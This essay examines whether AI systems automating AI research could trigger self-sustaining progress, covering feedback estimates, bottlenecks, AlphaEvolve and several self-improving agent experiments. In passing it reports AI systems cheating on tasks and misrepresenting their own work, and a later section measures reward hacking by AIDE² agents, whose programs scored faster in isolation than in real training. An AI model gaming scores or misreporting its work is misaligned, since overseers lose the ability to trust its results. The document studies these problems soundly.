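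Part of Naam's evidence is how AI performs on real research. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of internal research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was only about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the period as a whole. On METR's set of coding tasks, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks that take a person three hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for that difference to explain fully.

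These results are better evidence about autonomy than about feedback, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes could still make its user twice as productive. The lack of improvement over the seven months is more relevant to feedback. It suggests that gains in general capability were adding little to the models' research ability. If that continued, the research response in the economists' calculation would be weak. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

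### Which inputs produce the disagreement

The estimates can be put on one scale, where a loop of strength 1 is just strong enough to sustain itself. Naam's range follows from his factor of 5 to 10 if he measures strength the same way.

| Estimate | Situation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, before correcting for fixed chips | AI does all the research | About 1 or higher, very uncertain |
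| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI figures with fixed chips | AI does all the research | About 0.3 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | People and AI, 2025–2026 | A little under 0.6 |
| Naam | The present loop | 0.1 to 0.2 |

If AI does all the research, whether the gains sustain themselves depends most on the role of computing power. Ho and Whitfill's correction for it divides every estimate by three, which is enough to make a likely explosion unlikely. The rate of past software progress matters almost as much, since a tenfold yearly improvement implies returns about twice as high as a threefold one. Data could also matter, because some researchers think much of what looks like algorithmic progress came from better training data. If so, AI could repeat that progress only by producing such data itself.

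Estimates of the present loop's strength depend heavily on how far one trusts engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Using those answers in the same calculation, in place of Anthropic's fourfold gain, gives a strength of about 0.14 to 0.28, close to Naam's range. Most of the gap between the optimistic and sceptical figures could therefore come from which self-reported productivity gain is used.

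I think the evidence suggests that the loop is still below the threshold, but the margin is too small to rule out a change within a few model releases. Better evidence would have to come mostly from inside the companies. Ho and Whitfill want experiments that give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover, although testing the results at full scale would take a training run that few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

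## Whether useful research turns into better AI by itself

Even a good finding about AI doesn't improve the next model until someone has tested it at a realistic size, made it work with the developer's other changes, and trained the model. If AI systems produce findings much faster but this later work continues at its old pace, most of the extra findings will go unused. The estimates of feedback strength mostly leave this problem out, because they treat research effort as one quantity that rises as AI gets better.

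### From a finding to a successor model

Suppose an AI agent finds a change to the training method that makes a small language model learn 5% faster. A lot can still go wrong before that change helps produce an AI that is better at research.

The finding may be false because the agent had a lucky run, made a mistake in its code, or raised the score without improving the model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on automated AI research, reports that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work.

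A true finding may also fail to hold at larger scale. For example, a method that helps a small model learn rare words might do nothing for a large model that learns them anyway. Nobody knows how well small experiments can substitute for large ones. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve these extrapolations. But if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data they cite suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

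Next, the change has to work in combination with others. Two methods that each save 10% of training time may save only 12% together if both remove the same waste. Testing the combination takes computing time, and a large trial takes chips away from other trials, the main training run and paying customers. Even after a successful trial, a developer may sensibly leave out a change that promises a 1% gain but could make the training run unstable, because hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake in the run.

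Finally, the successor has to be better at research. A developer could use a 5% saving to train a slightly more capable model, but could also keep the money, or spend it on making the model better at customer service.

### A funnel with invented numbers

The losses at each step of this path compound. In this invented example, agents produce 1,000 apparent improvements while a company develops one model, and the company can run 20 large trials. The last column shows the results if the agents produce 10,000 apparent improvements instead.

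| Stage | How many pass | From 1,000 findings | From 10,000 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is correct | 50% | 500 | 5,000 |
| Still helps in a medium-sized model | 20% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Works alongside the other changes | 50% | 50 | 500 |
| Gets a large trial | 20 places | 20 | 20 |
| Enters the training run | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Makes the successor better at research | 30% | 3 | 3 |

Producing ten times as many findings doesn't change the last row, and the company has to pay for ten times as many small and medium-sized trials. Making more of the findings correct wouldn't help either. Doubling the number of large trials would help, because six findings would then reach the end instead of three.

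More findings could still be valuable if the company could tell which were best. Suppose one in 25 of the findings that are ready for a large trial is worth five times as much as the others. Fifty findings would include two of these, and 500 would include 20. With 500 findings, a company that could recognise the best ones in advance could fill all its large trials with them. A company that chose at random would pick about one of them, whether it had 50 findings or 500. The value of having more findings therefore depends on how well someone can predict which ideas will work. AI may help with this too. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed.

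### A short path into Google's training runs

Some findings avoid most of these losses. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent in which Google's Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best programs become starting points for further proposals. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the agent found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, one of the main calculations in Gemini. The calculation ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore helped speed up the training of the models it runs on.

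The new code took few steps to adopt because it does the same multiplication as the old code. Engineers could measure its speed on real chips at full size instead of guessing from a small model. It was also unlikely to interfere with changes to the learning method, and adopting it carried little risk. A new learning method would have none of these advantages, because it changes what the model learns.

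AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025, Google had used the rule for over a year, recovering on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind reports that the agent also cut the time needed to optimise the kind of code that sped up Gemini, from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

A 1% saving is small compared with the overall pace of progress. Training software has improved about threefold a year, and matching that would take about 110 separate 1% savings every year. That many is conceivable, because *From AGI to ASI* attributes most past efficiency gains to the accumulation of many small changes, and less to breakthroughs. But AlphaEvolve needs problems that a program can score, and code that engineers have tuned for years has a limited amount of waste left to remove.

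A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small, fast store of data. Similar work had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models, which suggests that some companies' code has much more room for improvement than Google's.

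All these figures come from Google, which sells access to AlphaEvolve. They are good evidence that an AI's discovery can be used in training a leading model, but not that any later Gemini became better at research as a result. Google DeepMind does not report what it did with the time it saved.

### Output that did not carry through

Kirgis and co-authors tested an earlier step, whether agents can do the research, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering for both questions, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

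Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and people who have long worked on a question may judge an unfamiliar approach harshly. Still, the agents got through the engineering but failed to produce a result that an expert would accept, and a finding shouldn't go any further without that acceptance.

Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Passing that review is easier than convincing a developer to risk a training run on the finding, because workshop reviewers only have to decide whether a paper is worth presenting.

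In the wider software industry, much of the extra coding done with AI doesn't seem to lead to more releases or downloads. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not increase to match. Some of the extra code may have improved each release, and some may have been for projects that programmers never meant to release. But the gap is about what we would expect if writing code had become much faster while testing it, reviewing it and deciding what to release had not. AI research involves more of this later work than most software development because its experiments are so expensive.

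### When only part of the work speeds up

Amdahl's law can be used to estimate how much such gaps matter. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work on a new model 10 times faster. Work that took 100 hours then takes 28, because 80 of the hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain. The whole process is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the process would be only 5 times faster.

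AlphaEvolve's saving fits this pattern. If making one calculation 23% faster cut the whole training time by 1%, that calculation took up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved only about 5%. The same formula can be applied to the software figures. If programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and did everything else at their old pace, a 30% rise in releases would mean that writing code had been a little over a third of the work. This estimate is rough, since more coding activity is not the same as faster coding.

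Some of the remaining time goes to waiting for machines. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If a company needs six months to produce a model and three of them go to the training run, automating everything else perfectly would only double its pace. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving would shorten that run by less than a day. The company might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or by finding ways to reach the same capability with less training, but it is unclear how much either method could help.

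Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, and better tools can change the list. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives the example of automatic differentiation. To train a neural network, a program has to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Researchers used to work out the formulas by hand for each family of models, which was slow and easy to get wrong. Once software did this, many more people could build neural networks and try new designs. Counting only the hours saved on existing projects would have missed most of the benefit.

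That example also supports the other side, because the deep learning boom required very large datasets and fast graphics chips as well as automatic differentiation. AI Prospects therefore predicts only incremental change from removing any single bottleneck, and a revolution from removing all of them.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models have become central to developing new ones. But he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because some of the gain is lost at every stage. He also thinks the losses will grow, with more wasted and repeated work as companies apply more agents and computing power to a problem.

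One of the three frictions Lambert describes is that AI can automate only narrow kinds of research. Agents do well when they have a single number to improve, such as a small model's prediction error. People who build leading models have to improve many things at once without making others worse, and a model with a lower prediction error is not always more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, researchers were very excited about AutoML, a set of techniques for choosing a network's design and settings automatically, but it never changed how he worked.

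AlphaEvolve's record fits this part of his argument quite well. It contributed to Gemini's training by working on a problem with one clear score, how fast a program ran. This shows that narrow research can be useful, but a company could collect many such speedups and still depend on people to decide what kind of model to build.

Another friction is that each additional agent contributes less. A researcher can gain a lot by directing three or four agents at once. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to reach a similar limit soon.

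That doesn't follow from the limits of human attention, since an AI manager could read far more reports in a day than a person can. The similarity of the agents, which Lambert also cites, is a better reason to expect a limit. If a thousand copies of one model all think of the same 20 experiments, most of the copies add nothing. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open how much more near-identical agents can achieve together than separately.

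The third friction is that people decide who gets the chips. Lambert writes that the improvements AI now makes are local and use less than $1 million of resources a day. He doubts companies will let AI systems run multibillion-dollar experiments entirely by themselves. He thinks this friction slows progress only a little but will never go away. In the invented funnel, it would affect the 20 places for large trials, and the effect would be large if people were slow to approve good ideas.

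Progress can accelerate despite losses if enough of each gain survives. Lambert's conclusion holds only if the losses are large enough to cancel the feedback, or keep growing until they are. He gives plausible reasons to expect this but no measurements. He also accepts that AI could soon replace most remote workers by some people's standards, so his argument is more about how fast AI will progress than how far.

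### Whether automation can spread to the remaining work

The main reply to Lambert, and to anyone who relies on Amdahl's law, is that AI may soon do the remaining 20% of the work too. AI systems now write the kind of code that people wrote two years ago, and they may later choose experiments and judge the results. AI Prospects points out that coordinating tools is a task that AI can take over like any other.

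In the same invented example, suppose AI takes over half of the remaining work in each round of development. The results depend on whether it also gets faster at the work it already does.

| Share of work done by AI | Overall speed-up if AI stays 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI's speed doubles each round |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| 97.5% | 8.2 | 26.9 |

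In the middle column, the overall speed-up approaches 10 but never reaches it. In the last column, it roughly doubles every round, even though people still do some of the work throughout. AI that does 90% of the work 10 times as fast as people produces a larger overall speed-up than infinitely fast AI that does 80%. But if a task that couldn't be sped up made up 5% of the original work, the overall speed-up could never exceed 20, however fast everything else became.

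Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion with a more general economic model. In their model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues rely on this result in their survey to argue that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion. The two papers do not support each other independently, because two of the model's four authors, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, also helped write the survey.

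The result depends on a condition that nobody has shown to hold. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow progress. The two cases that Kirgis and co-authors studied suggest that research judgement may be one such task, at least for the models they tested. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

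Automating researchers' work also doesn't remove the wait for experiments to finish. An AI may choose better experiments, but each one still needs its share of the chips. *From AGI to ASI* similarly argues that digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. The reply to Lambert is therefore strongest for tasks such as reviewing code and planning trials, and weakest for large trials and training runs, which AI could speed up only by reducing the computing needed to get a good answer.

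### Mathematics that does not train a model

A discovery outside AI research needs more steps to turn into better AI than one within it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors.

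Like OpenAI's earlier result on Erdős's geometry problem, the manuscripts do not improve any model unless someone uses them to do so.

A theorem may turn out to be useful in computing. AI models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, so a faster way to multiply them could save a lot of computing time. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying certain 4-by-4 matrices in 48 steps, improving on the best known method, which dated from 1969. But the 1% saving in Gemini's training time that Google DeepMind reported came from a more ordinary discovery, a better way to divide a large multiplication into smaller ones. A mathematical advance may save no computing time if it doesn't suit the kinds of numbers or chips that AI models use.

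The manuscripts could also become training data. *From AGI to ASI* compares this with human culture, in which people learn from books and tools earlier generations made. A later model could learn from the proofs, papers and software that earlier models produced, even if its basic design stayed the same. Checked proofs are especially useful for this because the developer knows they are correct. But 722 manuscripts are very little data compared with what a leading model learns from.

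The process that produced them might be more useful. A model can attempt an almost endless supply of mathematical problems, and a proof checker can identify which attempts succeeded. A commenter on Lambert's essay argues that such data will be so plentiful that Lambert's worries about complexity no longer apply. For that to be true, skill at proofs would have to carry over to choosing experiments and interpreting messy results. Some of it probably will, since both need careful reasoning over many steps. But a proof checker can't determine whether a training method will work at a larger scale, and Lambert considers it a big leap from getting better at some tasks to getting better at building models.

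### Indirect routes through chips and money

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study these indirect routes by treating the economy as an innovation network, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software helps engineers design better chips, which let a company run more AI researchers to improve the software. The network also includes the economic loop in which better AI pays for more research and chips.

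These routes can add up. As a simplified example, suppose that a 1% improvement in software leads directly to another 0.6%, which is too little to sustain itself, but also makes chips 0.7% better, and that each 1% improvement in chips improves software by a further 0.7%. The route through chips then adds 0.49%, and the total of 1.09% is enough to keep improvements growing.

AlphaEvolve has already made a small improvement to Google's AI chips. It removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit, and engineers included the new version in a later generation of the chips after checking that it worked correctly. According to Google DeepMind, the company was regularly using AlphaEvolve in chip design by 2026. But gains from better chip designs usually take years to arrive, because the chips must first be manufactured.

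*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* estimates that AI automating 13% of the tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times as much effect as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services, because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in hardware. In one simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

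The low figure of 13% depends heavily on how the basic model combines tasks. The model uses a standard formula, Cobb–Douglas, in which plentiful work by AI can always make up for scarce work by people. If AI does 80% of the tasks and becomes 10 times as productive, output rises about 6.3 times under this formula, compared with 3.6 times under Amdahl's law. If AI becomes 1,000 times as productive, output rises about 250 times, compared with less than 5 times under Amdahl's law.

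Davidson and colleagues say that this assumption excludes bottlenecks, which they consider important. If some tasks need people, each additional AI worker adds less, and growth slows again unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They present the result as showing what is possible. They add that growth could still take many decades to become explosive after automation passes the threshold, if the feedback is only just strong enough.

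## Experiments in which AI agents improve AI agents

The economic models of AI research assume that a better AI will also be better at improving AI. Researchers can test this on a single agent, though not on a company, because they can't rerun a company's history. An agent's code is small enough to rewrite in hours, and researchers can run the agent again from the same starting point as often as their budget allows.

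A rising score in such an experiment can mean very different things. The loop may have improved whatever proposes the changes, or it may simply have kept searching with the same method. Five experiments from 2025 and 2026 differ on this point:

| Experiment | What changes | What stays fixed | Who set the score | Does the improved system do the improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Training code of a small model | The agent that edits the code | Karpathy | No |
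| A-Evolve-Training | Training recipe of a larger model, and the plan for the next round | The starting code and top-level rules | NVIDIA, which ran the competition | No |
| AIDE² | Harness of a research agent | The models and the outer agent | Weco's staff | Only in a separate test |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness of a coding agent | The models and the rules for choosing which agent to edit | Makers of public benchmarks | Yes |
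| Hyperagents | Harness, including the part that writes new agents | The models and, in the main tests, the rules for choosing which agent to edit | The researchers | Yes |

None of the last three changes a model's weights. Bai and colleagues observe that people who work on software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops of this kind, which improve something outside a frozen model.

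### Agents that improve another model's training

Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, has the simplest loop. An agent edits a short training program, trains a small language model on one graphics chip for five minutes, and keeps the edit if a single score improves. That allows twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight. The trained model has about 124 million weights, far too few for competent programming, so it could never replace the agent that trains it. Such short runs also favour changes that help within five minutes, and these may not help in a training run lasting months.

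*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop at Amazon with a much larger model, a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron with 30 billion weights. Results took hours or days instead of minutes. The agents competed in a public contest on logic puzzles, in which everyone started from the same model. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents worked in parallel. One reran the baseline to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different kinds of change, such as a new mix of training data. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the plan for the next round. The contest score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, which placed eighth among about 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87.

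The agents used an internal test to guide their work. In the third round, they raised the model's score on this test from 0.84 to 0.93, largely by training it to do better on equation puzzles, but its contest score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The planning agent then stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked for changes that should help in the contest, even if they lowered the internal score. In the fourth round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the contest score reached its best value.

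Shi and colleagues take this reversal as evidence that the loop can discover something about its own search, because the loop changed what counted as evidence. That seems a little generous. People had already instructed the planning agent, in rules it could not edit, to trust the contest score over the internal one. The agent still had to notice the gap and find a way around it, which is useful research work. The contest score is also a weaker check than it looks, because the loop used it between rounds. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their claim rests on one campaign that nobody has repeated.

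Each round started from the same human-checked code rather than from an earlier round's winner, and only the written plan and a record of results carried over. An earlier design, in which specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work, had failed because accidental variations accumulated along with the intended changes. Using the same starting code made the trials comparable, but it also limited how far one round's gains could build on another's. The design has no step in which the trained model replaces the agents that train it. The team ran the same loop on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but had no human results for comparison.

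### What AIDE² discovered

AIDE² goes further because it produces a research agent. All its results come from Weco, which developed it. The run began with a stripped-down agent that always tried to improve its highest-scoring solution. The loop accepted seven of the 99 rewrites, between steps 2 and 85. These raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the main run may have been lucky.

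Unlike the first agent, the final agent divides its solutions among five strategies, such as cautious edits or aggressive rewrites. It favours the strategies that have done well but still tries those it has tested least. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy. This helps when a strategy has stopped producing gains but its best solution is worth keeping.

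The final agent also has a better memory. The first agent put the full record of its earlier attempts into most of its prompts, so the prompts grew throughout a run. The final agent uses a short summary and adds reminders of recurring errors only when at least 15% of its attempts have bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than the first agent's on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent could make more attempts when money was the limit.

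Some of the additions probably do nothing. The final agent has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on finished runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. They say it is unclear which parts of the agent produce its gains.

The next table gives the results on the four outside benchmarks. Higher scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

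| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | FML-Bench (machine-learning research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Accepted at step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Accepted at step 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
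| Weco's human-built agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both discovered agents clearly beat the starting agent. Results against the human-built agent are more mixed, with a tie on FML-Bench and an easy win for the final agent on ALE-Bench. However, the human-built agent did no better on ALE-Bench than the stripped-down starting agent, so its two years of development had not helped with that kind of problem. On WeatherBench 2, the discovered agents found much the same improvement in every run, while the starting and human-built agents found something comparable in at most one run out of three. This large difference is the most surprising result because none of the selection tasks involved weather or physics, but it comes from a single task.

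*AIDE²* (2026), a summary of Weco's announcement by Noqta, a company that builds agents for businesses, describes the result as eight days of automated work beating two years of expert tuning. But the outer agent was the human-built agent, so the automated work relied on those two years of tuning. A production agent also has to stay compatible with existing product features, which the discovered agents did not have to do. The discovered agents are complicated and hard to interpret, which Srikanth and colleagues expect will make them harder to deploy.

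### Whether the agents cheated less

An agent selected for its score may learn to raise the score without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues measured this on a type of task that had not been used to select the agents. The agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, and could see only how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then put the programs into real training runs. They counted a program as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster by itself but, in training, either lost over half of that gain or crashed.

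The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. Weco's human-built agent scored 39%. The test had 38 cases, so these percentages correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 cases, and the final agent had about three fewer than the human-built one. According to Noqta, Weco's July announcement gave somewhat different figures but showed the same trend, with the rate falling from 63% to 34% and the human-built agent at 42%. The test cannot distinguish deliberate cheating from a program that simply works badly outside the test.

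The hidden scores probably helped. About a quarter of the rewrites that the loop graded and rejected had beaten the best agent on the scores agents could see but scored worse on the hidden ones. The final agent also includes a reminder in every request for code that unseen data will decide the score.

During the run, the outer agent noticed that one task's scoring program failed on every test case whenever any one case failed. It patched the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair was correct, but it shows that a rewrite could affect part of the system that graded the agents.

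### Putting the improved agent in charge

The same outer agent proposed every change in Weco's main run. A search can keep setting records even if its method doesn't improve, just as someone who repeatedly rolls ten dice and keeps the highest total will see the record rise for a while without getting better at rolling dice.

A swap test gives the original and improved improvers the same budget and the same starting agent, so it can distinguish compounding from more search. If the original improver instead spent $10,000 raising an agent's grade from 0.70 to 0.75, and the improved one spent $10,000 raising it from 0.75 to 0.78, the second gain would be smaller but might have been much harder to achieve. The comparison shows which improver is better only if both start with the same agent. The budget should be measured in money or computing power instead of rounds, since an improver that uses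 twice as much on each round may look better without being more efficient.

Weco's ignition test, which put the agent discovered at step 47 in the outer role, meets these conditions fairly well. The discovered agent and the human-built one each had 50 steps, and most of the cost of each step went on grading, which was the same for both. Over three runs each, the average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent in the outer role and 0.782 with the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the human-built one after about 40. That could mean the discovered agent searches faster, but the runs varied too much to be sure.

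Another invented example shows roughly how many runs would be enough. Suppose that final grades from the same improver vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. With three runs on each side, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.008 between the averages, so a real advantage would have to be about 0.016 to stand out, which is over a fifth of the main run's total gain. Detecting an advantage half as large would take about a dozen runs on each side. At the main run's speed, 50 steps take four days, so the whole comparison would take about three months if the runs were done one after another, or many machines if they were done in parallel.

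Weco compared the discovered agent with a strong baseline, the human-built agent that already ran the outer loop. If the *starting* agent would have done much worse in that role, then matching the human-built agent would mean that the loop had produced a better improver than the one it started with, though not a better one than the agent running the loop. Nobody has reported how the starting and discovered agents compare in the outer role. Even a clear win over the human-built agent would show only one round of feedback. For the gains to compound, the promoted agent would have to build another that beat it in the same test.

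According to Noqta, Weco calls its result "Net Positive", the first level on its own scale of recursive self-improvement, and says it has not reached the second, "Ignition". Weco also says it does not believe the current system is near an intelligence explosion.

### Agents that edit themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the improved agent does go on to make further improvements. The name comes partly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Because such proofs are almost never possible in practice, the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead. It also keeps many variants of the agent, an idea borrowed from Darwin.

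The process begins with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines the records of its test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and may be picked in a later round. The models behind the agents stay frozen, and the agents cannot alter the rules of the archive.

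After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. Its score on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. For example, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports a similar rise, from 17% to 53% on some of the SWE-bench problems, for an agent that also edits its own code.

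The discovered agent also outperformed the starting agent when both used other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the SWE-bench run, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the problems and the discovered agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they solved 23% and 33%, respectively.

In one comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, so better agents joined the archive but were never used to make changes themselves. Scores rose at first, then levelled off well below those of the full system. In a second comparison run, the system kept no archive and always edited the newest agent, so one bad change could hold back every later agent. This run also did worse than the full system. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would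 have discarded them.

The first comparison is evidence that letting improved agents do the editing helps. It falls short of a swap test because it equalizes the number of rounds but not the computing power used. An agent that makes several attempts at each change uses more computing power per round than the original, which may explain some of its advantage.

The experiment also relies on the assumption that agents that solve more coding problems are better at improving themselves. This is plausible, because editing an agent is a coding task, but coding skill does not always carry over even from one coding task to another. For example, the best agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

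### Agents that edit the way they improve

The assumption fails outside programming, since an agent that became much better at writing poetry would be no better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed procedure, designed by people for coding, that turned an agent's test results into instructions for the next change.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also made the part that rewrites the agent editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. One does the task, and the other, called the meta agent, rewrites the program, including itself. Both parts start out deliberately simple.

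They tested the system on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and designing the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds each:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
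| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Letting the meta agent change made a clear difference, but the hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine could have been due to chance. It is safer to conclude that hyperagents worked without the human adaptation than that they improved faster than a system that had it. On programming tasks, the two systems improved by about the same amount.

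A further experiment comes closer to a swap test. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, and gave them the new task of grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They froze the meta agents so that further changes to them couldn't affect the result, and allowed 50 rounds. The original meta agent produced a median gain of zero, while the evolved ones produced large gains. When the researchers transferred the two parts of the program separately, the meta agent accounted for nearly all the benefit. It had developed general methods, such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking which changes had worked.

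This is better evidence of an improved improver than anything from AIDE², because the original and evolved meta agents differed so clearly on a task that neither had seen. But the original was very weak. The first task agent scored zero on the grading task because its answers were in the wrong format, so an improver that had learned to check the format would immediately have had a big advantage. Weco tried to improve an improver that was already good, which is much harder than getting one that achieves nothing to work. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

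### What a fixed score can teach

People chose the main score in all five experiments. Zhengyao Jiang, Weco's chief executive, said the same of his own field in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026): "We automated the search. The human moved up the stack, not out of it." He meant that engineers now design the tests that agents try to pass.

Agents eventually learn all they can from a fixed test. If it has 100 tasks and two agents solve all of them, the loop has no basis for choosing between them. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that self-editing agents improve more slowly or stop improving once their test can no longer distinguish better versions from worse ones. The university's researchers, with collaborators at the chip company NVIDIA and the start-up Flower Labs, have developed a method meant to let agents keep improving past that point. Srikanth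 and colleagues cite related work in which the evaluators develop along with the agents they score.

If the agents and the test both changed, though, a higher score could mean better agents or an easier test, so researchers would still need a separate, fixed set of tasks to compare an early improver with a late one. The agents would also need a reliable way to recognise good work. Der Spiegel (2026) reports the concern that an open-ended loop may stop after the first round if an AI can't tell whether its own work is good. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a review of research on language models, treats it as an open question whether gains like those of AIDE² would keep compounding beyond limited benchmarks.

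### The objection that such loops are old

The computer scientist Peter Bentley objects that loops like these are decades old, and plenty of evidence supports him. By the early 1990s, researchers were breeding computer programs through repeated variation and selection, and Schmidhuber had described a neural network that could modify its own weights. Some of what today's systems discover was also already known. The rule that AIDE²'s final agent uses to choose between strategies dates from 2002, and one of the rewrites that the loop rejected would have divided solutions into separate "island" populations that occasionally exchange members, an idea from the 1980s.

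The reply is that the loops now improve research agents, which can in principle take over the search for better research agents. Most earlier systems improved settings, designs or small programs for a particular problem. A factory timetable, for example, cannot search for a better timetable. Language models can also read an error message and propose a repair, whereas older methods relied mostly on random changes.

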